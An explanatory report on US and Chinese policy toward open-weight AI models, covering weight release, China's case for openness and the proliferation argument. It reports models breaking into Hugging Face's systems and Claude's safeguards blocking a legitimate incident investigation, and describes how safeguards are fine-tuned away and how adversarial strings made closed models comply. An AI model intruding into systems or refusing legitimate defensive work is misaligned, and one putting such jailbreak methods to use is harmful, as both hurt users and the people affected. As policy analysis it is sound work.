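# Open-source AI as a safety measure or a safety risk in US and Chinese policy

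## What it means to release a model's weights, and why governments disagree about it

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts from random values, which the developer's computers adjust over weeks or months, using huge amounts of text, until the model gives useful output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Training is the expensive part, and afterwards anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. A copy works exactly as well as the original.

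The developers of the strongest American models keep the weights on their own servers. A customer of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT sends in a request and gets an answer back, but never has access to the weights. These models are called closed. Other developers post the weights for anyone to download, usually on Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of AI models. Their models are called open-weight. The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether to encourage or restrict open-weight releases, and both have recently changed their positions.

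### What a developer hands over

Moonshot's latest model went from closed to open within two weeks. On 23 October 2026, the company began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, Moonshot had the same powers over its model that Anthropic has over Claude. It could log requests, close the account of a customer who was planning a cyberattack, tighten a filter overnight, or take the model offline. After releasing the weights, Moonshot kept these powers over its own service but lost them over every copy that somebody else runs.

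Users gained the control that the company gave up. They can run the model on their own machines, so confidential data never leaves the building and no supplier can cut them off. Amazon (2026) cited its customers' wish for this kind of control as a reason for releasing its own open-weight model, Ergo. Running a model locally can also make it faster and more reliable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait for a distant data centre to reply. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the biggest need specialised hardware. Anyone can download a model of Kimi's size, but only those who own or can rent a good deal of computing power can run it.

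Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. The same technique can change what a model will and will not do, which is the starting point of the safety argument.

Developers add safeguards to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks. They train some of these into the weights, so that the model refuses, for example, to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others are separate programs that the service runs to scan requests and answers. A person who downloads the weights can leave out the scanning programs and try to train the refusals away. Hedlin (2026) favours open release but concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often do this easily. In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a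 Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that people can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something else.

People also have legitimate reasons to want a model with fewer refusals. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first turned to Claude to help them investigate. Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. The investigators made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Brookings recounts.

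A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a model a month after publishing it can release a corrected version, but cannot change or withdraw copies of the old one that others have downloaded. A licence is a weak substitute for control over those copies. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

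Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent others from reproducing its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer needs only an ordinary customer's access to ask a closed model many questions, save the answers, and train on them. The new model may imitate the original well, though it is not a copy.

### Open-weight and open-source

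In ordinary software, "open source" means that the human-readable code is public, so others can inspect it, change it and rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model released with its weights, training code and information about its training data, but few developers release all three. With the weights alone, a user can run and modify a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch or check what went into it. Özcan and colleagues therefore argue that the label "open source" usually overstates how transparent a release is.

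Politicians seldom distinguish between open-source and open-weight models. When President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", the most prominent Chinese example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model released the day before. American officials use the phrase just as loosely. This matters little in a debate about danger, since the weights let a person run and alter the model whether or not the training data is public. It matters more for claims about trust, because nobody can fully audit a model from its weights alone.

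Licences also vary. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese developers, describes a move towards looser terms. In 2024 Alibaba restricted some versions of its Qwen 2.5 model to research. In 2025 it released Qwen3, and the startup DeepSeek released R1, under standard software licences that allow almost any use, including resale.

### Who releases what

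In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available model was a closed American one, and the strongest open-weight model was Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to track models over time. The closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of about three months' progress. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap in 2026 at four months. Other capable Chinese open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

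The national pattern has exceptions on both sides, since releasing weights is a commercial decision that companies sometimes reverse. The most telling exception is Alibaba, which has long released the weights of more models than any other Chinese company but launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a service only on 16 November 2026. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), from the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that the previous version, Qwen3.8-Max of August 2026, was the first in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published, and that the company still plans to release the smaller Qwen4 models. The launch therefore looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than the break with earlier flagships described in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Baidu, another Chinese company, had moved from closed to open. Its chief executive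 was among the country's loudest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

On the American side, Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, the best result for an American open-weight model and about three months behind Kimi. OpenAI released a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in 2025. The startup Thinking Machines Lab has Inkling, with 952 billion parameters, and the chip maker Nvidia has its Nemotron series. Yet American firms build few large open models from scratch. A Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026 found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because Nvidia and its rival AMD each uploaded more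 than 200 models in the period, many of them tuned to run well on the company's own chips.

No one knows exactly how widely people use open models, because downloaded models don't send usage data to their developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most careful count, tracking about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Alibaba's Qwen, and American models had 723 million.

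Other measures point the same way:

| Measure | Chinese share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked open language models | 56% | to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| New models that developers built on an existing open one | 70% | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | 73% | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |

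Researchers lean a similar way. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among the language-model papers it examined that relied on a single model family in 2026, 44% used an open-weight one, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese family. In South Korea, 49.3% of the models that local accounts put on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on a Chinese model, up from 1.2% in 2023. That figure comes from a Korean think tank, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Price is part of the reason. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), gives list prices per million output tokens (word fragments) of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.

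Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Automated software tests fetch the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Totals also vary with the counting method. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), also in the *Global Times*, reported three billion Qwen downloads in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand had counted for the family's whole history up to March. Every count shows the same trend, but its size is very uncertain.

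Download totals are of limited use in the safety debate because most downloads are of small models. In the Hugging Face data that 华尔街见闻 reported, models under one billion parameters made up 83% of all downloads of models of known size, and those above 100 billion made up only 1%. The large totals are good evidence of Chinese influence over what the world's developers build on, but very little evidence of how many people hold a model strong enough to worry a security service. Even a single copy might be enough to cause harm if a malicious user held it.

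### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). English-speaking specialists tend to keep the two apart. By AI safety they usually mean preventing harm from accidents, misuse, or a system that acts against its makers' intentions. Security suggests an adversary, such as a spy, a hacker or a hostile state. In a Chinese document on AI, *anquan* may mean either or both, and it may also cover the control of political content or the risk that a foreign supplier stops deliveries. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues point out that these rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for unexpected abilities.

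Two governments can therefore sign a sentence about "AI safety" while worrying about different things. A Chinese official who says that open models serve *anquan* may mean that a country holding the weights cannot be cut off from the model. An American who reads "safety" in the translation thinks of bioweapons and finds the claim bizarre. The English terms also shift. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which people in the field read as a change of priorities. A Chinese translator could easily miss that change, since *anquan* can translate both "safety" and "security".

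### No one in charge of release

Some people hope that an international AI agency could resolve this disagreement. States would set it up by agreement as a standing body with its own staff and some authority over its members. Proposals differ mostly in how much authority it would have. A weak agency would publish assessments and suggest standards, while a strong one would test models, inspect laboratories and decide whether a developer may publish a given set of weights. Its inspections would be somewhat like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

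No international agency has such power over model release today. That includes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models, but it is the law of one bloc. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI in a declaration that did not distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. The United States and Britain did not sign it. As a result, Özcan and colleagues write, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent model after hardly any testing.

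Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back, and governments disagree about whether that is good. China's official case treats it as the benefit, because a country with its own copy does not need the goodwill of a foreign company or government. Many Western safety researchers and officials see it as the danger, because a criminal group can have a copy too. Views within each country are also mixed. Xi praised open source but, in the same speech, warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. In the United States, writers such as Hedlin want the government to pay for more open-weight models, provided they are safer.

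Much of the disagreement depends on facts that people can investigate. How much harm can someone do with the best open-weight model that they could not already do with a closed service, an older model or a search engine? Can developers build safeguards that a determined user cannot remove? Is a country more independent if it can download the weights but must still buy foreign chips to run them? If governments agreed on a rule, could anyone detect a breach before the file was on thousands of hard drives?

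## China's official case for open source as inclusion and resilience

The Chinese government was encouraging open source before China had any strong language models to release. Xi used the phrase "open source and openness" in Shanghai in July 2026, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, traces it to a 2017 national AI plan. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the government made open-sourcing institutions' code a priority of its five-year plan in 2021, arguing that this sped up scientific and technological development. These policies were domestic, but since 2023 Chinese leaders have also presented open source to foreign governments as something China offers to countries that cannot build strong models of their own.

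### The official texts

The case rests on five documents. Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China later sent it to a United Nations commission as its *Contribution by China* (2025). In the opening, China asks countries to give development and security equal weight, which Xi repeated in 2026. At the Shanghai conference of July 2025, the organisers published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in full. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the "AI+" plan, which aims to put AI into nearly every part of the economy by 2035.

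The two newest texts date from 17 July 2026. One is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi's keynote at that year's Shanghai conference, the first he had attended in person. The other is an action plan on AI cooperation from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning ministry, which China Daily summarises in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The wording of the 2023 text used below comes from *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary by a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment.

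| Date | Text | Wording on open source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | One line "encouraging" open-source AI | Sheehan |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | "build cross-border open-source communities and secure, reliable open-source platforms" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan | "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible" | China's State Council |
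| 17 July 2026 | Xi's keynote | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | Xi |
| 17 July 2026 | NDRC action plan | A global ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed" | China Daily |

The passages on open source are short, and none mentions model weights. They use "open source" to cover code, tools and datasets as well as models. The State Council went into the most detail, mostly about measures within China. It wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to count such work when assessing staff.

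The official texts also leave room for exceptions. The 2025 action plan supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but does not say who decides what is sensitive. It also calls for safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source communities. Both a developer who wanted to publish a very strong model and an official who wanted to stop it could therefore cite these texts.

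### From public good to security

The argument that Chinese officials and scholars build on these texts has five steps:

1. AI is a public good that everyone should be able to use.
2. If the best models are available only as services that foreign companies sell, poorer countries will fall behind.
3. A country that depends on such a service can lose it overnight, if the company or its government so decides.
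4. A country that holds the weights can go on running the model whatever the supplier does.
5. Publishing weights therefore makes countries more secure.

Chinese government documents cover public goods and poorer countries at length but are much vaguer about the danger of being cut off. Chinese legal scholars describe that danger most clearly.

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Published model weights come close to this definition because a download takes nothing from the next user, whereas a company can refuse customers access to a model behind a paid service. Chinese officials use the term more loosely. The NDRC presented its plan as a way to advance Xi's idea that AI "should be an international public good that benefits humanity", according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development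 Action Plan Released* (2026). In his speech, Xi said that China, "as a responsible major country", provides such goods, but his examples were a UN resolution, two policy documents and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and he did not mention Kimi or Qwen. Jiang (2026), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, links open source to this idea more directly in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, arguing that AI should be a shared resource that a few countries should not monopolise, and counting open-source code among the ways to achieve this.

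Xi used his strongest language about poorer countries, asking governments to help them build up their own abilities and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan connects this to China's account of its own past, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and foreign powers then preyed on it for a century. Officials in Washington tend to dismiss such language, but Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of expert reactions, that those officials are not the intended audience. She writes that the fear of exclusion probably carries more weight in countries with no leading AI company, which is most of the world.

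Xi referred only indirectly to the risk of being cut off. He opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States. The 2023 initiative had already criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, made the argument explicitly in a June 2026 journal article. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, summarises their argument that a government relying on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model, and may lose the service at any time. A closed model from a domestic company would solve the data and inspection problems, but the company could still stop the service. Only possession of the weights rules that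 out. With the weights, a ministry, a bank or an army can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". In this sense openness is a kind of security, because holding the weights reduces dependence on an outside supplier, much as a hospital with its own generator is more secure than one that relies on the grid. The connection is easier to make in Chinese, where *anquan* already covers a secure supply, but it also holds in English.

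A cut-off like the one Zhang and Xu describe then happened when the American government ordered Anthropic to end foreign access to its latest models. The government later reversed the order. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the episode unnerved American technology executives, who feared it would hurt their government's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Downloading an open model would avoid such a cut-off, but it may not make a country independent, since the country still needs chips to run the model and will want newer versions.

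The argument also leaves out the danger that a model can't be taken back once it is published. Chinese scholars are aware of this. Gu noted at the same roundtable that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. In response to this kind of concern, a senior engineer at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. That may be reassuring about hostile states, but it is less so about criminal groups, which could do plenty of damage without threatening China as a whole.

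### What WAICO offers

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025 and presented it as an answer to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. It lists senior ministers from Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos and an official from the Russian president's office among the representatives, and notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania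 and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance roads, ports and power stations. The bank attracted members with loans. Cheung and Wang argue that WAICO's equivalent is access to models, which China has already provided.

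This is an inference. The Foreign Ministry's notice describes WAICO's purpose only in general terms, as cooperation and governance for the benefit of humanity, and does not mention models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) is more specific. This report by the RCC, a group of communications agencies from former Soviet states, six of whose members joined WAICO, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives, and common technical standards and "supporting an open‑source ecosystem" among its functions. That falls well short of a promise to supply models. In his speech, Xi made three concrete pledges for the next five years, none of which involves giving anyone a language model: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI that China would build with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning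 system for 30 countries.

A promise of models would add little anyway, because anyone can download Kimi K3 whether or not their government has joined WAICO. Members could instead gain help with using the models, such as trained staff, computing power and technical support. The NDRC's plan includes much of this, with sections on computing, talent, data and standards. The plan doesn't name WAICO, but *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". In *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026), an article for the Atlantic Council, Ferrari expects WAICO to become a way to promote Chinese models directly to governments, with the free weights attracting them and Chinese training and support helping them build on the models.

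Nobody knows yet how much of this will happen. Wu (2025), writing from Fudan University in *From innovation to deployment*, complained that the 2025 action plan had no mechanism for carrying out its promises on sharing technology. The 2026 pledges are more specific but modest, since 5,000 places in five years is a thousand a year for the entire developing world. Sheehan suspects that China will deliver less than it did on the Belt and Road, its overseas construction programme, because the economy has slowed and the government has less money. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in the DigiChina collection, thinks the offer should appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have mostly gone badly.

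### What China gains

Analysts and Chinese scholars also give several reasons for open release that have more to do with China's own position than with the Global South. Some of these reasons are better supported by evidence than others.

China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the country had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to a text on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite. They report that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Open release helps because outside developers improve the models for free and users run them on their own machines. Webster notes that with few chips, a Chinese startup struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time.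 Zweifel-Keegan puts the point more critically, saying that open weights shift the cost of computing to the countries that adopt them.

The shortage is well documented. The idea that Beijing supports open release because of it is mostly the analysts' conclusion, though some Chinese writers come close to saying so. In a 2025 article in the magazine *People's Tribune*, Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a Chinese path that secures technological autonomy while drawing on a worldwide open-source community.

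Open weights may also help China's chip makers. Nvidia's lead depends partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Once a popular model's weights are public, any Chinese chip maker, including Huawei, can tune its products to run that model well. Liang said that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, although it took four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia. The government wants better domestic chips. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary, shows that Xi pressed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on chips and software in April 2025. The "AI+" plan also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and related software, but its section on computing does not mention open-source models and its section on open source does not mention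 chips. The link between the two is an inference, and not an especially strong one, because a Chinese developer could give Huawei its weights in private.

Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in November 2025 that the company had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reversed that decision after DeepSeek released R1. Li said that openness made a company famous and that some of the attention could then turn into paid business. Li also said that Zhipu, as a Chinese company, had no other way into the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service. A customer who doesn't trust a server in Beijing with their data may be willing to run the same model on a server in their own country.

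This explains companies' behavior better than the state's, and companies can also choose to keep their models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao. At Alibaba, engineers argued in January 2026 for releasing everything, while managers put more weight on income from paid access, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite.

The most strategic motive is spreading Chinese standards. Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules on their own. His article is good evidence that the idea circulates among Chinese legal scholars, but not that the government has adopted it. Officials do say openly that they want common standards. Xi asked for more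 "alignment and coordination" on governance rules and technical standards, but did not specify whose rules and standards countries should adopt.

Zhang's theory is difficult to square with the official case, because if downloading a model frees a country from its supplier, it is hard to see how it could also bind the country to the supplier's rules. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, offers one way to reconcile the two. She argues that China gives the weights away and sells the products and services around them, much as Huawei won a lasting place in many countries' telephone networks. A country could then be safe from having its model switched off and still depend on Chinese suppliers for most of what makes the model useful. Sharma infers the motive from this pattern. The pattern makes commercial sense for Alibaba at least, since Webster points out that developers who use Qwen may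 well send more business to the company's cloud service.

Zhang and Xu also see a legal advantage. American export controls can stop a shipment of chips, but when Zhang and Xu wrote, no American rule restricted published model weights. They argue that Chinese models could therefore spread as a "technological spillover" that American regulators would find hard to block. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang add that by July 2026, people in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin.

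### How far Xi committed himself

Many foreign commentators took Xi's speech as a firm promise. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. Ferrari wrote that China's lead in open models had become "explicit state policy" that month, and noted that within days Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its flagship model.

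The speech itself supports much less, since Xi mentioned open source in only one line, under the first of four headings. Under the second, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "secure and controllable". Near the end, he called for constant work on "measures to forestall loss of control". Webster sees in this the Party's familiar habit of demanding development and security together. Xi said in 2014 that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development", and China's main regulation on generative AI contains a similar formula. In Webster's reading, the government has embraced open models but has not yet decided how to balance them against control.

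Sheehan, who annotated the speech separately, also thinks the line on open source only restated existing policy. He had expected more, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a sales pitch to foreign governments. A leader fully committed to open models would probably have given them more than one line.

Alibaba's behaviour is also inconclusive. Earlier in 2026 the company had offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has its own data centres and gains by drawing customers to them. Its return to open flagship models after the speech was partly commercial too, because it sought a share of what other firms earn by running them. The government was still considering restrictions ten days before the speech, when Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called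 in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Not every mention of control, though, is a warning against open weights. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" AI mostly meant technology controlled by the Chinese state rather than a foreign supplier. That concern is a good reason to favor open weights. Since the early 2020s the word has also meant human control over AI systems, which is a reason for caution about releasing the strongest ones. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, knows of no earlier time when Xi applied "loss of control" specifically to AI, and she doubts that he means quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergencies in generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content.

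Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster concludes that officials have so far found the risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens unnoticed. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model might change their minds, partly out of concern for China's reputation, and Webster recalls the recriminations over Covid. Proof that a model had helped someone make a new pathogen might also do so, although officials could respond by requiring better safeguards and still allow release.

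They may also think they have time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that because American models are ahead, any extraordinary danger will probably appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. That reasoning depends on the size of the American lead, which Webster put at about six months in August 2026.

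## The case for treating released weights as proliferation

If a government waits for a disaster before acting, it can stop later releases, but the model that caused the disaster will still be on thousands of hard drives. Many safety researchers therefore want governments to decide whether to allow a model's release before it is published. They call releasing a dangerous model "proliferation", a term from nuclear policy for the spread of weapons, or the means of making them, to people who did not have them.

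Few of these researchers object to open models in general. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues listed a "Proliferation Problem" among three reasons to regulate the most advanced models, but also wrote that open-sourcing can be an important public good. Özcan and colleagues point out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capabilities and risks to be grouped together. Most people who treat released weights as proliferation argue only that developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of danger, at least for now.

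### What has to be true

The argument starts from a model that gives a malicious user real help with something very destructive, usually a cyberattack on vital infrastructure or the making of a biological weapon. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) said that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers, and warned about the models expected next. That warning has since come true for hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, although closed models carried out that attack.

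The evidence on biology is less clear. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's practical laboratory knowledge before releasing it. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, and the best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A sceptic can accept these scores and still doubt the danger, because answering questions about laboratory problems is different from growing a pathogen.

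The proliferation argument also requires that release be irreversible, and this part of it is well supported. A developer can publish a safer version later, but Seger and colleagues explain why the users of most concern won't install it. People usually want ordinary software updates because the updates protect them, but a safety update to a model removes abilities, so anyone who wants those abilities keeps the old file.

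The argument also requires that safeguards be easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes more skill, roughly what a graduate course in machine learning teaches, plus suitable data and some computing power. Most users can skip that work because other people have already posted thousands of versions with the safeguards removed, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes. Open weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

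Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training, and a closed model only by what it can do when run as its developer intends. Under this standard, an open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

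Finally, one release serves every malicious user at once because, like any public good, the weights aren't used up when someone copies them. Building a frontier model takes a large company, but many more people can afford to run one. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and about $4 an hour to run on rented chips.

### Who gains most from a release

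Some malicious users gain less than others from a release because they could get a similar model anyway. Commey (2026) presents a simple model of this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. When a developer withholds a model, each group looks for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a closed service or waiting for a rival's release. If a group finds one at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publication helps a group only if it still has no substitute, so the expected gain at time *t* is *q* × e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the model is to the group.

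Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Under the formula, publication has 39% of its full value to the sophisticated attackers after one year and 50% to the defenders. Its value to opportunistic criminals is still nearly 100%, because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

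The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies that Commey compares is best under some set of them. But the formula shows that the proliferation argument is strong when the threat is small groups and individuals, because withholding a model mainly stops them. Withholding does little to stop a foreign intelligence agency, and may delay a hospital's security staff longer than it delays the agency.

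Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the same tool. For ordinary software, publication usually favours defenders, because attackers would find the flaws anyway and a patch reaches most users automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively expect the opposite for highly capable models, because developers struggle to locate the cause of a fault inside the weights, their fixes are partial, and many users never install them. But this reasoning is about flaws in the model itself. In a cyberattack, the flaws that matter are in the victim's systems, and the victim can use the same model to look for them.

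Seger and colleagues concluded that developers should not openly release some future models, "at least not initially", but should do so once society had better defences. In the meantime, developers could release a model in stages or give researchers and auditors special access.

### From a forecast to a red line

In 2023, the usual comparison was with computer security. Anderljung and colleagues compared withholding a dangerous model to researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, moved the argument much closer to arms control. It argues that publishing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction is potentially a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are more likely than governments to build a bioweapon. It calls for an international agreement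 against publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The 2026 statements vary in tone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists irreversibility and weaker safeguards among the risks of open weights, but it also covers their benefits for research and suggests judging a release by the harm it adds to what is already possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in *Import AI 465*, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Clark wrote that most ideas about AI safety rest on control, meaning that a few companies run the models and a government can intervene with those companies. Clark expected publishing K3's weights to spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI", but also to bring a boom in entrepreneurship.

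### Amodei's reply to the industry letter

K3 also led to talk in Washington of banning Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded by signing Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei explained his position in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, three days after the letter.

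Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian state, of which China is the most capable, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether Chinese companies publish their weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

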